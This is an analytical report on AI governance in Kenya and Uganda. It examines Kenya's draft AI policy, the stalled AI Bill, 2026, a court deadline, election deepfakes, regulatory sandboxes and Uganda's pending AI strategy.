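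Under the declaration, Kenyan law will govern how data is accessed, processed and used in future programmes. Kenya keeps its authority over its public data, and public institutions must still protect personal information. These terms are sound but add little, since Kenyan law would apply to a Kenyan ministry anyway. Capital FM's account does not mention where the data would be stored, whether Anthropic could train models on it, or what would happen to it when a project ended. A health project's contract would need to specify all three. If the draft's storage rule became law, the X-rays might have to stay on a server in Kenya while the company's models ran somewhere else.

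## The AI Bill, the court deadline and the move from policy to law

Most of what the draft policy promises depends on an act of Parliament that the ICT ministry has yet to start writing. Senator Karen Nyamu has already written one, the AI Bill, but a Senate committee has advised against proceeding with it. iAfrica reports that the High Court has set a deadline of 13 May 2027, though it is not clear what the government must do by then. A new AI law is unlikely before the general election in August 2027.

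### From the draft policy to a government bill

Besides the planned governance act, the draft would change existing laws. Published summaries do not list them, but the proposed duties suggest a few. The Data Protection Act would need to change to let people challenge decisions made partly by a machine. Rules on training AI with songs and books could go into the Copyright Act, and protection for content moderators could go into employment law.

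Amendments could take effect sooner than a new act because the bodies that would enforce them already exist. If Parliament replaced "solely" with "mainly" in section 35 of the Data Protection Act, token human approval would no longer exempt an automated decision from the section. The ODPC could enforce the change with its present staff. But some rules have no obvious place in any existing act, such as a rule on how to test software before a hospital, a school or a court uses it.

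In late November John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, told a National Assembly committee that work on a government bill would begin in January 2027 with the Attorney-General's office. According to The Standard, the bill would deal with accountability, transparency, discrimination in automated decisions, human oversight and personal information. Synthetic media is not on that list, although fake videos and images were among the MPs' main worries. The draft policy covers them, so the bill probably would too. The reports of the hearing contain no date for finishing the bill.

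John Kiarie, who chairs the committee, wanted to know when a law would arrive. He also asked for details of local AI inventions, research, public awareness campaigns and training for government officers, and how likely it was that AI, which works mainly in English, would cause Kenya's traditional languages to die out. An act could do little to prevent that. The draft's plan for shared collections of speech and text in Kenyan languages would help more, and it needs money rather than new legal powers.

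### What the AI Bill would do

Nyamu, a nominated senator from President Ruto's party, published her bill on 19 February 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a summary for senators, describes an AI Commissioner with much stronger powers than the National Council would have at first. The Commissioner could inspect premises, demand records, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines.

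The Public Service Commission would advertise the post, interview candidates and send three names to the president, who would choose one for Parliament to approve. Candidates would need a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field and ten years of management experience. The Commissioner would serve for five years and could serve a second term.

The bill calls the office independent, but the president could remove the Commissioner on the ICT minister's recommendation. The Public Service Commission would first investigate the complaint, and the grounds for removal include serious misconduct and "incompetence". The law firm Oraro thinks this procedure would protect the Commissioner from arbitrary dismissal if the government applied it well. It is better than letting a minister dismiss the regulator at will, but the ICT minister should not make the recommendation, because the minister is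 responsible for promoting AI. The Public Service Commission could send its findings straight to the president instead.

A common objection to the bill is that it overlaps with existing regulators. Clause 14 would partly address this by letting the Commissioner delegate powers to another statutory regulator, so the Central Bank could inspect a bank's credit model on the Commissioner's behalf. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes the Commissioner as enforcing the Data Protection Act, which would make the overlap with the ODPC almost total. This description appears to be a mistake, because the clause that Oraro reproduces refers to "this Act", meaning the AI law.

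The Commissioner would put AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The high-risk class would cover systems used in critical sectors such as healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Read literally, that list would put an app that tells a farmer when to water beans in the same class as software that looks for tuberculosis. The bill defines "high-risk" more narrowly, requiring "significant risks", but leaves the details to regulations. Until those regulations came out, the developer could not be sure which class the app was in.

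Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before launch. They would keep records for at least five years and file a compliance report every year, according to EY. If a system affected employment, they would also have to estimate how many jobs it might displace. TechCabal reported that every high-risk system would need prior approval, but the digest does not mention this. In the digest, companies would do their own assessments, and the Commissioner would review those for public-sector systems.

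The Bill sets two levels of penalty. Someone who deployed an unacceptable-risk system, or skipped a required risk or workforce assessment, could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Someone who failed to make the required disclosures, or obstructed the Commissioner, could face a fine of up to 1 million shillings, six months in prison, or both. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty.

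Some of the penalties are badly balanced. A startup that broke the conditions of a regulatory sandbox would risk two years in prison, while a company that gave the Commissioner false information would risk six months. The threat of prison would deter many companies from joining a sandbox.

The ban on unacceptable-risk systems has a more serious flaw. People should be able to find out from the law what could send them to prison, but the digest describes these systems only as posing "severe threats" and leaves the classification to the Commissioner. The EU's AI Act lists the practices it bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in the law itself. Bowmans notes that Nyamu's bill is partly modelled on the EU act and has concerns about the bill's scope, certainty and proportionality.

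### The Senate committee's objections

The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April and sent it to its ICT committee, which was due to report by 2 May. *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026) gives 5 May as the deadline for public comments, so the committee could not have reported on time and read every submission. It tabled the report on 7 October, five months late.

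iAfrica reports that the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill because AI legislation should wait for a national policy. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, adds that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry. He shares some of that concern, because many Kenyan AI firms are startups that adapt open-source tools and have little money, but he points out that rejecting the bill leaves the original problem unsolved.

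Ngugi describes a somewhat more burdensome bill than the Senate's digest does. He mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on a company's turnover, neither of which appears in the digest. The digest does include the prison terms and the long list of duties, so the committee's main objection does not depend on the Authority or the turnover-based fines.

A committee can only advise, while the full Senate debates a bill's general principles at the second reading and votes on whether to continue. The Senate listed this stage for 26 November, but no outcome had been published by 1 December, according to iAfrica. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, showed no recorded vote when it was last updated in August. The bill has stalled, but there is no report that the Senate has voted it down.

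### Policy first or law first

Vellum makes a case similar to the committee's, arguing that countries increasingly prefer flexible principles to rigid rules while an AI industry is young. This is only partly true, since the EU and South Korea have both passed AI acts, but Kenya has far fewer officials and lawyers than either to apply a detailed law.

Take a four-person firm in Eldoret whose software recognises maize diseases in photographs. If the Commissioner classed the software as high-risk because it serves agriculture, the firm would have to complete two kinds of assessment, keep records for five years and file annual reports. The founders could in theory go to prison for launching without the right assessment. These requirements and penalties are far too heavy for a product whose worst likely mistake is a wasted bag of fungicide.

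But this is a reason to amend the bill. The committee could have proposed a narrower high-risk class, less paperwork for small firms and prison only for deliberate harm. Waiting for the policy would not spare startups from regulation, because the draft policy also sets duties for high-risk systems.

A better argument for waiting is that Nyamu's bill and the draft policy propose different models of oversight, and it makes sense to choose between them once. If Parliament passed the AI Bill now and a government act a year later, Kenya could pay to set up and staff an office, then have to merge or abolish it.

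The case for a law is now based on harm that is already happening. Three petitioners who took the government to court in Kerugoya argue that the Data Protection Act has no AI-specific rules on transparency, explanations or impact assessments, and no specific protection against algorithmic discrimination. Onunga, writing in *The African Journal of Information and Communication*, argues more moderately that the Act provides important safeguards, but that Parliament did not design it to deal with biased or opaque systems or to provide for monitoring them after launch.

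The petitioners somewhat understate what section 35 already offers people when a decision is fully automated. Their argument is much stronger for systems that use little or no personal data, and for harm to a whole group.

The lack of rules can also hurt people who want to use AI. In April 2026 Justice John Chigiti set aside a High Court judgment because AI tools had produced the pleadings, the documents that set out a party's case. He said AI would become part of Kenyan law once legislators had produced a framework, according to HapaKenya's *High Court declares that legal pleadings drafted by AI are illegal* (2026). The applicant had to pay costs for using tools that no written rule had expressly forbidden. An AI act might help in such cases, but a short change to the Civil Procedure Rules would be faster. The judge invited the committee responsible for those rules to consider such a change.

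A pending bill binds no one, and neither does a policy, as supporters of an immediate law rightly point out. In a November case about foreign traders, Justice David Mburu held that the government cannot enforce a bill before it becomes law unless it has some other legal basis, according to Radio Generation's *Why court dismissed petition against Ruto’s foreign traders announcement*. Even after the AI Bill passed, the government would have to recruit a Commissioner, fund the office and write regulations on risk classes, so the bill would not help someone harmed by a biased model this month.

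The committee is right that this bill needs major changes and that Kenya should settle on one model of oversight. Its argument that every new rule should wait is much less convincing. Parliament could extend section 35 without choosing between a Commissioner and a Council. The ministry could also reuse the bill's better clauses on human review, sandboxes and the public register, which would save time in January.

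### The Kerugoya petition and the May deadline

The three petitioners, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, argued that the ICT ministry's delay in producing AI rules breached the state's constitutional duty to protect people's rights, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. They asked the court to order the government to develop and publish a comprehensive draft AI policy framework.

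The petitioners allege a very broad range of harms, including unfair credit scoring and recruitment, surveillance, job losses, addictive products for children, AI-written university essays and interference in the 2027 election. This breadth shows how many areas lack specific rules, but it also makes a precise remedy difficult, because a judge can order a ministry to publish a document much more easily than to end algorithmic discrimination.

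The petitioners also asked the court to stop the government from deploying high-risk AI while the case was pending. On 5 February Justice Edward Muriithi refused at that stage, because the order would have been far-reaching and the court had not yet heard from the government. He certified the case as urgent and set a hearing for 19 February, according to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026). His caution was sensible because, depending on what counted as high-risk, a general halt could have switched off the software that helps hospitals find tuberculosis.

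No reports of later steps in the Kerugoya case have been found. The High Court deadline of 13 May 2027 may come from that case, since both concern the same subject, but this is unconfirmed. The only report found of the date is from iAfrica. As of 5 December, no copy of the judgment had been found, nor any account of the case name, the judge's reasoning, the exact orders or the penalty for missing the deadline.

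The link between the two is uncertain. The petitioners asked for a draft policy, and the ministry published one in July, so a judge who ruled in their favour in November would presumably have ordered something more, such as a final policy or a bill. MPs asked about the timetable for AI rules at the late November hearing, but the reports in The Standard and Kahawatungu do not mention a court deadline. The date falls exactly six months after 13 November, so the judge may have given the government six months, as another judge did that month in the case of the seven state departments.

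How hard the deadline is to meet depends on what the court ordered.

| If the court ordered the government to | Could it comply by 13 May 2027? |
|---|---|
| Publish a draft policy | It already has, in July 2026 |
| Adopt a final policy | Yes, if Cabinet approves the draft this winter |
| Report on its progress | Yes |
| Send a bill to Parliament | Possibly, if drafting goes smoothly |
| Have an AI act in force | Almost certainly not |

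The last of these would also raise a constitutional problem, because ministers can propose a law but only Parliament can pass it. Article 261 of the Constitution lets the High Court act when Parliament misses the deadline for a law that the Constitution requires, which can eventually lead to the dissolution of Parliament. The Constitution does not require an AI act, so Article 261 would not apply.

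Officials who miss a court deadline usually risk being held in contempt of court. A recent case in Kisumu suggests how a judge might respond. The High Court ordered the government to set up a framework for managing public protests, then cited officials, including the inspector general of police, for contempt when they did not fully comply. In September, the court considered their apology and the steps they had taken, and gave them four months to report on their progress, according to allAfrica's *Court Gives State 4 Months to Report On Public Protest Management Framework* (2026).

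If the judge in the AI case took the same approach, a ministry with an approved policy and a draft bill would probably get more time. A ministry that had left its policy waiting for Cabinet approval would be in a much weaker position. The government could also appeal and ask a court to suspend the order. Either way, it should publish the judgment and explain how it intends to comply, because companies and rights groups need to know what will happen in May.

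### What can fit before the election

Under the Constitution, the next general election falls on 10 August 2027, but Parliament will have less time than that to pass bills. Before the August 2022 election, the National Assembly last sat in June, and MPs will also be busy with the budget and their own campaigns. A bill that has not passed by the end of a parliamentary term lapses and has to be reintroduced in the next one.

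The ministry's plan leaves 19 weeks between the start of January and 13 May. In the table, officials finish a first draft in about two months. That would be quick, since the policy took eight months to go from its opening workshop to a published draft.

| Step | Earliest realistic time | Before 13 May? | Before the election? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves the policy | December 2026 or January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
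| Officials draft the bill | January and February | Yes | Yes |
| The public comments on it | March | Yes | Yes |
| Cabinet approves the bill and sends it to Parliament | Late April | Just about | Yes |
| Both houses pass it | June, if they treat it as urgent | No | Unlikely |
| Regulations are ready and a regulator can enforce them | 2028 | No | No |

The AI Bill is the best guide to how long the parliamentary stages might take. It took just over nine months to go from publication to its listed second reading. At the same pace, a government bill published at the end of April 2027 would reach that stage in early February 2028, unless the election ended its progress first. The government can move faster, as it does with the annual finance bill, which Parliament normally deals with in about two months, but that bill has a fixed deadline and does not go through the Senate.

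Like the AI Bill, a government bill would probably concern counties and have to go through both houses. If they passed different versions, they would need to negotiate a common text. The president would then have 14 days to sign the bill or send it back.

The public comment stage is both the easiest and the riskiest to shorten, because a rushed consultation could lead to another court case and delay the law by much more than the few weeks saved. A month for comments in March would still let the bill reach Parliament before 13 May, but only if officials finished drafting on time.

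The ministry does not have to wait for Cabinet before it begins preparing the bill. Officials could start now on the parts that Cabinet is unlikely to change, such as human review of important decisions, and leave the powers of the National Council until later. This would give them a few extra weeks.

Nyamu's bill has a head start, but it faces a hostile committee report and must still pass three more stages in the Senate and then the National Assembly. It could become law before the election only if the ministry backed it and agreed to large amendments early in the year, and there is no sign of that. An approved policy and perhaps a government bill by May are more likely, with the next Parliament deciding whether to pass the bill.

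### Deepfakes during the campaign

The MPs who questioned Tanui in November were most concerned about their own election. Mohamed Tubi, the MP for Isiolo South, told the hearing that people were already targeting politicians with fabricated images, which could ruin a reputation before the victim could respond. Other members feared that fake recordings would mislead voters or intimidate candidates.

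Tanui agreed that people could use AI to impersonate leaders and damage trust in the vote. He said the government was working with the electoral commission, the communications regulator, the commission that deals with hate speech, and the police to detect and investigate manipulated content. The MPs wanted more practical measures, including monitoring in all 47 counties and simple ways for citizens to report abuse.

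Existing law gives officials less power over false content than it did a year ago. In March the Court of Appeal struck down two offences of publishing false information because they were so broad that they could cover people who forwarded a message without knowing it was false, as Syekei, Cuyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kenya’s Court of Appeal upholds cybercrime law*. In July the High Court struck down a state committee's power to have websites blocked without a court order, according to allAfrica's *High Court Nullifies Sections of Cybercrimes Law Allowing Website Blocking* (2026). The March ruling left most of the cybercrime act in force, and victims can still sue for defamation.

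Both rulings protect voters as well as publishers. A government that could block websites on its own authority during a campaign might be tempted to block its critics. But the rulings mean that officials will often need a judge or a platform's cooperation to get a fake video removed.

The AI Bill's deepfake offence could face the same problem in court. It would punish anyone who distributes AI-generated content that uses a person's likeness without consent, if the content is likely to cause harm or "misinformation". As the digest describes it, the offence does not require the person to know that the content is fake. Someone who forwards a fake recording of a governor to a family WhatsApp group, believing it is real, could be guilty along with the person who made it. Parliament could fix this by limiting the offence to people who know the content is fake and intend to deceive.

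Even a well-written offence would often be enforced too late. Suppose a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race appears on Saturday 7 August, three days before the vote. The police might find who made it by October. The candidate needs a denial out by Saturday evening that voters will believe, and the electoral commission needs someone at each big platform who will answer the phone that weekend.

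Officials can arrange this without an act. The commission could run one national reporting line, publish its own statements on a page that voters already know, and agree on emergency contacts with the platforms before the campaign starts. County staff could pass on rumours and fakes in local languages that a team in Nairobi might miss. This would be cheaper than permanent monitoring in 47 counties and less open to abuse by politicians who want to remove criticism along with the fakes.

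## The October 2026 talks between Kenyan and Ugandan lawmakers

John Kiarie's National Assembly committee, which would probably examine a government AI bill, met Uganda's parliamentary ICT committee at Kenya's Parliament in October 2026 to discuss how to regulate AI. The meeting was on a Wednesday, probably 14 October. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Uganda lawmakers seek new approach to regulating AI* reports that the committees agreed to stay in touch and share their experience of making laws. They did not agree on any joint rules.

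The Ugandan lawmakers came because Uganda is working on its own legal framework for AI and other new technologies. Kenya's ICT ministry briefed them on the infrastructure, policies and laws that AI requires. The lawmakers also asked about Kenya's digital hubs, more than 300 of which were open by April, and about how counties help spread digital services. An earlier committee of Ugandan MPs visited Kenya to study the planned technology city at Konza, the Huduma public service programme and the country's digital migration, according to an undated notice from the ICT ministry.

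Kenya had no finished AI law when the Ugandan lawmakers visited. Its policy was still a draft, and a week earlier a Senate committee had advised against proceeding with the AI Bill. Kiarie's committee was still gathering evidence. In October, the National Assembly gave it a month to study AI in schools and healthcare while MPs considered a separate AI law, according to UA.News' *Kenyan parliamentary committee given a month to report on AI*. In November, the High Court gave the government and Parliament until 13 May 2027 to complete Kenya's AI rules, according to iAfrica.

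### One law for many technologies

Kiarie told the Ugandans that lawmakers should not concentrate on AI alone. He mentioned cryptocurrency and the Internet of Things, and argued that a law about a single technology could soon be out of date.

Uganda's government had already reached a similar view while drafting a national AI policy at its Cabinet's request. Officials decided that AI "does not exist in isolation" and switched to a wider strategy that also covers blockchain, cloud computing, big data and quantum computing, according to Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance in *Ministry Engages Stakeholders on Uganda's National Emerging Technologies Strategy*. Kenya's draft policy also covers other technologies, but only if they pass its scope tests.

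Data protection law is the best evidence for Kiarie's view. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, but section 35 imposes the same duties on a lender that rejects borrowers using a new language model as on one that uses an old statistical model. Uganda's data protection law has a comparable provision. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that Ugandan rules apply to an AI system because of what it does, such as processing personal data or providing a financial service, and not because it is AI.

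An earlier Kenyan proposal shows how a narrow law can go wrong. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya petitioned Parliament for a bill that would have required people and companies working in robotics and AI to register with the government. The National Assembly's communication committee reviewed it in early 2024, but technology experts objected and it went no further, Orembo writes. They worried, among other things, that compulsory registration would stifle innovation because so many sectors use AI. AI has since become a routine part of ordinary software, so the same rule might now apply to a large share of Kenya's software firms.

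But Kiarie's own examples show the limits of his argument. A cryptocurrency exchange can lose its customers' savings, while a badly secured camera can let a stranger watch someone's home. A duty general enough to cover both, such as "manage risks responsibly", would be too vague for either company to know what it had to do. Kenya has already passed a separate law for cryptocurrency businesses, the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act, 2025.

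Broad wording is especially risky in criminal law. Kenya's Court of Appeal compared two broadly worded offences to "unguided missiles" in its March ruling on false information, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down 'fake news' sections of cyber law* (2026).

Kiarie is right about the duties that companies and officials owe to people. An act could give anyone refused a loan or a benefit by an automated system the right to reasons and a human review, whatever technology the system used. Technical requirements, such as how to test diagnostic software, would fit better in regulations, which a ministry can update without a new act. Criminal offences need to be narrow, even if Parliament has to amend them more often.

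### Uganda's plan for a single bill

Members of the Ugandan committee said their country's laws on telecommunications, technology and communications had become hard to interpret and apply, and that courts had struck down parts of some of them. Uganda is therefore considering a Telecommunications, Technology and Communication Bill, which would combine their provisions in one law. It is unclear whether the bill would include rules on AI.

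The Ugandans probably had in mind a 17 March ruling by Uganda's Constitutional Court, which nullified the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act, 2022 and declared criminal defamation unconstitutional (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Uganda declares criminal defamation unconstitutional, strikes down cybercrime law*, 2026). The nullified provisions included rules on unauthorised access to data, sharing information about children without consent, malicious information and misuse of social media.

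A single bill could remove duplicate definitions and make it easier for a company to find the rules that apply to it. But it would not have prevented this defeat. The court ruled that Parliament had passed the amendments with too few members present for a quorum, according to *Constitutional Court nullify key provisions of the Computer Misuse Act*, an alert from EU SEE, a network that monitors conditions for civil society.

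A single bill could even make such a mistake more damaging. In March the missing quorum brought down the whole amendment act, including the parts nobody would call censorship. If Uganda put its telecoms licensing, cybercrime and AI rules into one bill and passed it without a quorum, it could lose all of them. It would be safer to keep speech offences in a separate bill, since they are the most likely to end up in court. The Speaker should also have members counted and the number recorded before each vote.

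Kenya offers a similar lesson, since its courts have struck down government measures over poor public participation. David Ochieng, the MP chairing the debate on Kiarie's study, said lawmakers and outside groups should help draft an AI law so that nobody would challenge it in court. Consultation can't guarantee that, but it removes one of the easiest grounds for a challenge.

### The M-Pesa comparison

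Kiarie cited M-Pesa as an example of a technology that didn't fit existing legal categories, recalling that people disagreed over whether it belonged to banking or communications. He said Kenya set regulatory "riverbanks" within which the service could operate while the authorities studied its effects.

Safaricom had a telecommunications licence but no banking licence when it launched M-Pesa in March 2007. The Central Bank did not consider the service banking, because Safaricom would not lend out its customers' money, and gave the company a letter of no objection. Safaricom kept customers' balances in a trust account at a commercial bank, separate from its own funds. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act only in 2011, when millions of people were already using mobile money, and detailed regulations followed in 2014.

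Mobile money has never fit into a single category. AFI (2025), from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of financial regulators, lists the Central Bank, the Competition Authority and the Communications Authority as regulators of Kenya's market. In Uganda, the central bank, the communications regulator and the trade ministry share this role. This suggests that a technology can grow under several regulators, which gives some support to the draft policy's preference for coordination over a single AI regulator.

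The comparison is much weaker as an argument for letting AI develop first and legislating later. The Central Bank was dealing with one service from one company, which had an office in Nairobi and a licence it could lose. The bank could have withheld its letter before the launch. The most obvious danger was that customers would lose their money, and the trust account dealt with much of that. A customer who lost 500 shillings would also notice quickly and complain.

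AI in Kenya has few of these features. The foreign chatbots that Kenyans now use did not need government approval, and their developers can change them overnight. Many financial institutions already use AI. No equivalent of a trust account would work equally well for recruitment software, a translation app and a system that reads X-rays. The harm can also be much harder to see. A woman rejected for a job by biased software may assume that someone better applied, so a regulator that relies on complaints might not learn of the problem for a long time.

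M-Pesa is a better guide to particular uses of AI by organisations that already need a licence. The Central Bank could let a bank try a new credit model under set conditions, much as it did with Safaricom, and withdraw permission if the results were bad. A health regulator could do the same with a hospital's diagnostic tool. Neither regulator could easily do this for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks.

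Officials first need to know where AI systems are already running. The Standard reported on a roadmap, proposed at a webinar for African legislators, that would start by identifying existing AI systems and pilots. Interim rules on use and procurement would follow, along with a named officer responsible for AI. Kiarie told the webinar that Parliament should examine how the state develops, buys and deploys AI. That would be a more useful starting point for government systems than the M-Pesa story, because the state can set conditions for anything it buys without waiting for a new act.

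### How a sandbox works

The Ugandan delegation also proposed a regulatory sandbox in the ICT ministry to test new technologies before regulators decide how to govern them. The sandbox would be a more formal version of Kiarie's riverbanks. The table uses the example of a hypothetical lender that wants to try out a new credit model.

| Stage | What the company and the regulator do | The lender's trial |
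|---|---|---|
| Entry | The company applies, explains what it wants to test and shows how it will protect customers | The lender has already checked the model for bias on old loan applications |
| Limits | The regulator sets the size and length of the trial and decides which rules, if any, to relax | 2,000 borrowers, loans of up to 10,000 shillings, six months |
| Monitoring | The company reports results and problems, and the regulator can stop the trial | Staff recheck every refusal and report the figures for men and women each month |
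| Exit | The regulator allows wider use, asks for changes or refuses | The model refused too many women with good repayment records, so the lender has to fix it first |

Uganda already has two sandboxes for finance. The Bank of Uganda runs one for financial technology, including products that use AI, and the Capital Markets Authority published guidelines for another in 2025. According to Chambers and Partners, both require applicants to define what they will test, show that consumers have safeguards and report to the supervisor. Companies in a sandbox must still obey the data protection and computer misuse laws.

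Kenya's AI Bill might be more lenient. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes the Bill's sandboxes as supervised tests, often with relaxed compliance requirements. How much this matters depends on which requirements a regulator relaxes. A startup can skip an annual report during a six-month trial without hurting anyone. But borrowers in a lending trial may need the loan, so they should keep their rights to privacy, an explanation and a human review. They should also know they are taking part in a test.

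In Uganda the lender would probably apply to the central bank's sandbox. A sandbox in the ICT ministry would be more useful for products that have no obvious regulator, such as recruitment software. But the ministry also promotes AI. It supported Sunflower, a language model for Ugandan languages that the local organisation Sunbird AI launched in October 2025. If Sunflower or a competitor entered the sandbox, the ministry would be judging a product in which it had an interest. It could avoid this by leaving the final decision to an independent panel.

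Kenya's experience with sandboxes is promising in finance but hard to judge elsewhere. The Capital Markets Authority opened one in 2019, where the Nairobi company Pezesha tested a crowdfunding platform for loans to small businesses, and Kenya issued crowdfunding regulations in 2022. The Communications Authority also has a sandbox, which OECD's *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya* entry credits with enabling more collaboration between innovators and the regulator. More collaboration is a reasonable aim, but it does not show whether any test led to a better product or rule. Before Kenya or Uganda opens another sandbox, it would help if regulators published how many companies had applied to the existing ones, how many had finished and what the regulators had changed as a result.

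Even a well-run sandbox would have limits. A trial with 2,000 borrowers can show whether a model treats women unfairly, but it might miss an error that affects one customer in 50,000. It also can't show what would happen if every lender used the same model and rejected the same people. And a developer can change its model after leaving the sandbox, so the regulator would need to decide when a new version requires a new test.

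Joining a sandbox is voluntary, so it mostly attracts companies willing to let a regulator watch them. The people who make fake election videos will not apply, and a foreign company whose chatbot already has many Kenyan users has little reason to. A sandbox also cannot settle political questions. A trial could measure how often a face-recognition camera misidentifies people at a bus station, but Parliament would still have to decide whether the police may use it there.

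### Where Uganda's AI policy and law stand

Unlike Kenya, Uganda has yet to launch a national AI strategy. In April 2026, its ICT ministry promised to have a strategy for AI and emerging technologies ready by June, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Uganda to Unveil Comprehensive AI and Emerging Tech Roadmap by June*. In late May, the ministry was still reviewing a report on the country's readiness for AI at a workshop with UNESCO, according to its *Government of Uganda and UNESCO Validate Uganda's AI Readiness Report*. June passed without a launch, and on 1 October Nalubwama (2026) reported a new target of the end of the year in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year*.

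Later that month the ministry launched a separate five-year data strategy, which it expects to cost about 1.66 trillion Ugandan shillings. Aminah Zawedde, the ministry's top official, described it as a foundation for the "upcoming" AI strategy, according to allAfrica's *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031*.

Chambers and Partners found that Uganda had no AI act in early 2026 and that the ministry was still choosing between a standalone act and rules for each sector. The ministry had expected to decide by the end of 2025. The government's science and innovation secretariat has recommended an act, while the communications regulator has set up a task force to write its own AI strategy. Uganda could therefore end up with the same kind of overlap that Kenya has between its two proposed councils.

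Officials are already encouraging regulators to go ahead. Julian Rweju, a director at Uganda's National Information Technology Authority, told an audience at an expo held by the national ID authority that a policy may take so long that much of it is out of date by the time it arrives, Nalubwama reports. She wants each sector to write its own rules, as the Bank of Uganda recently did. Her approach could fit with the MPs' plan for a single bill, because a general law could set out people's rights and leave the details to sector regulators. But the bill would need a way to resolve conflicting rules, or companies would face the same confusion about which ones apply.

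One of Rweju's examples shows why some rights can't wait. She said the government uses national ID numbers to track what people search for on its websites, so that someone who often looks up farming information can be offered related services. That may help a farmer, but a person who searches for HIV treatment may not want the state to keep a profile of her interests. Chambers and Partners note that Uganda's data protection law requires organisations to disclose why they process personal data, but not that they use AI to do it. Christopher Kantinti, an official at the national ID authority, said at the same event that people should be able to have an AI system's decisions about them corrected.

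Any common rules for Kenya and Uganda are more likely to come through the East African Community than through the two committees. In March 2026 ministers from its member states adopted a declaration that supports national AI policies in line with a regional framework, according to CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026). Two Community institutions are coordinating work on a regional AI strategy. Each parliament would still write its own law under the declaration and the strategy.

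The committees could make that easier by showing each other their bills before introducing them. If both countries used the same definition of a high-risk system and accepted the same test reports, a company in Kisumu could sell its software in Kampala without paying for a second assessment. Each parliament could still set its own penalties and choose its own regulator.
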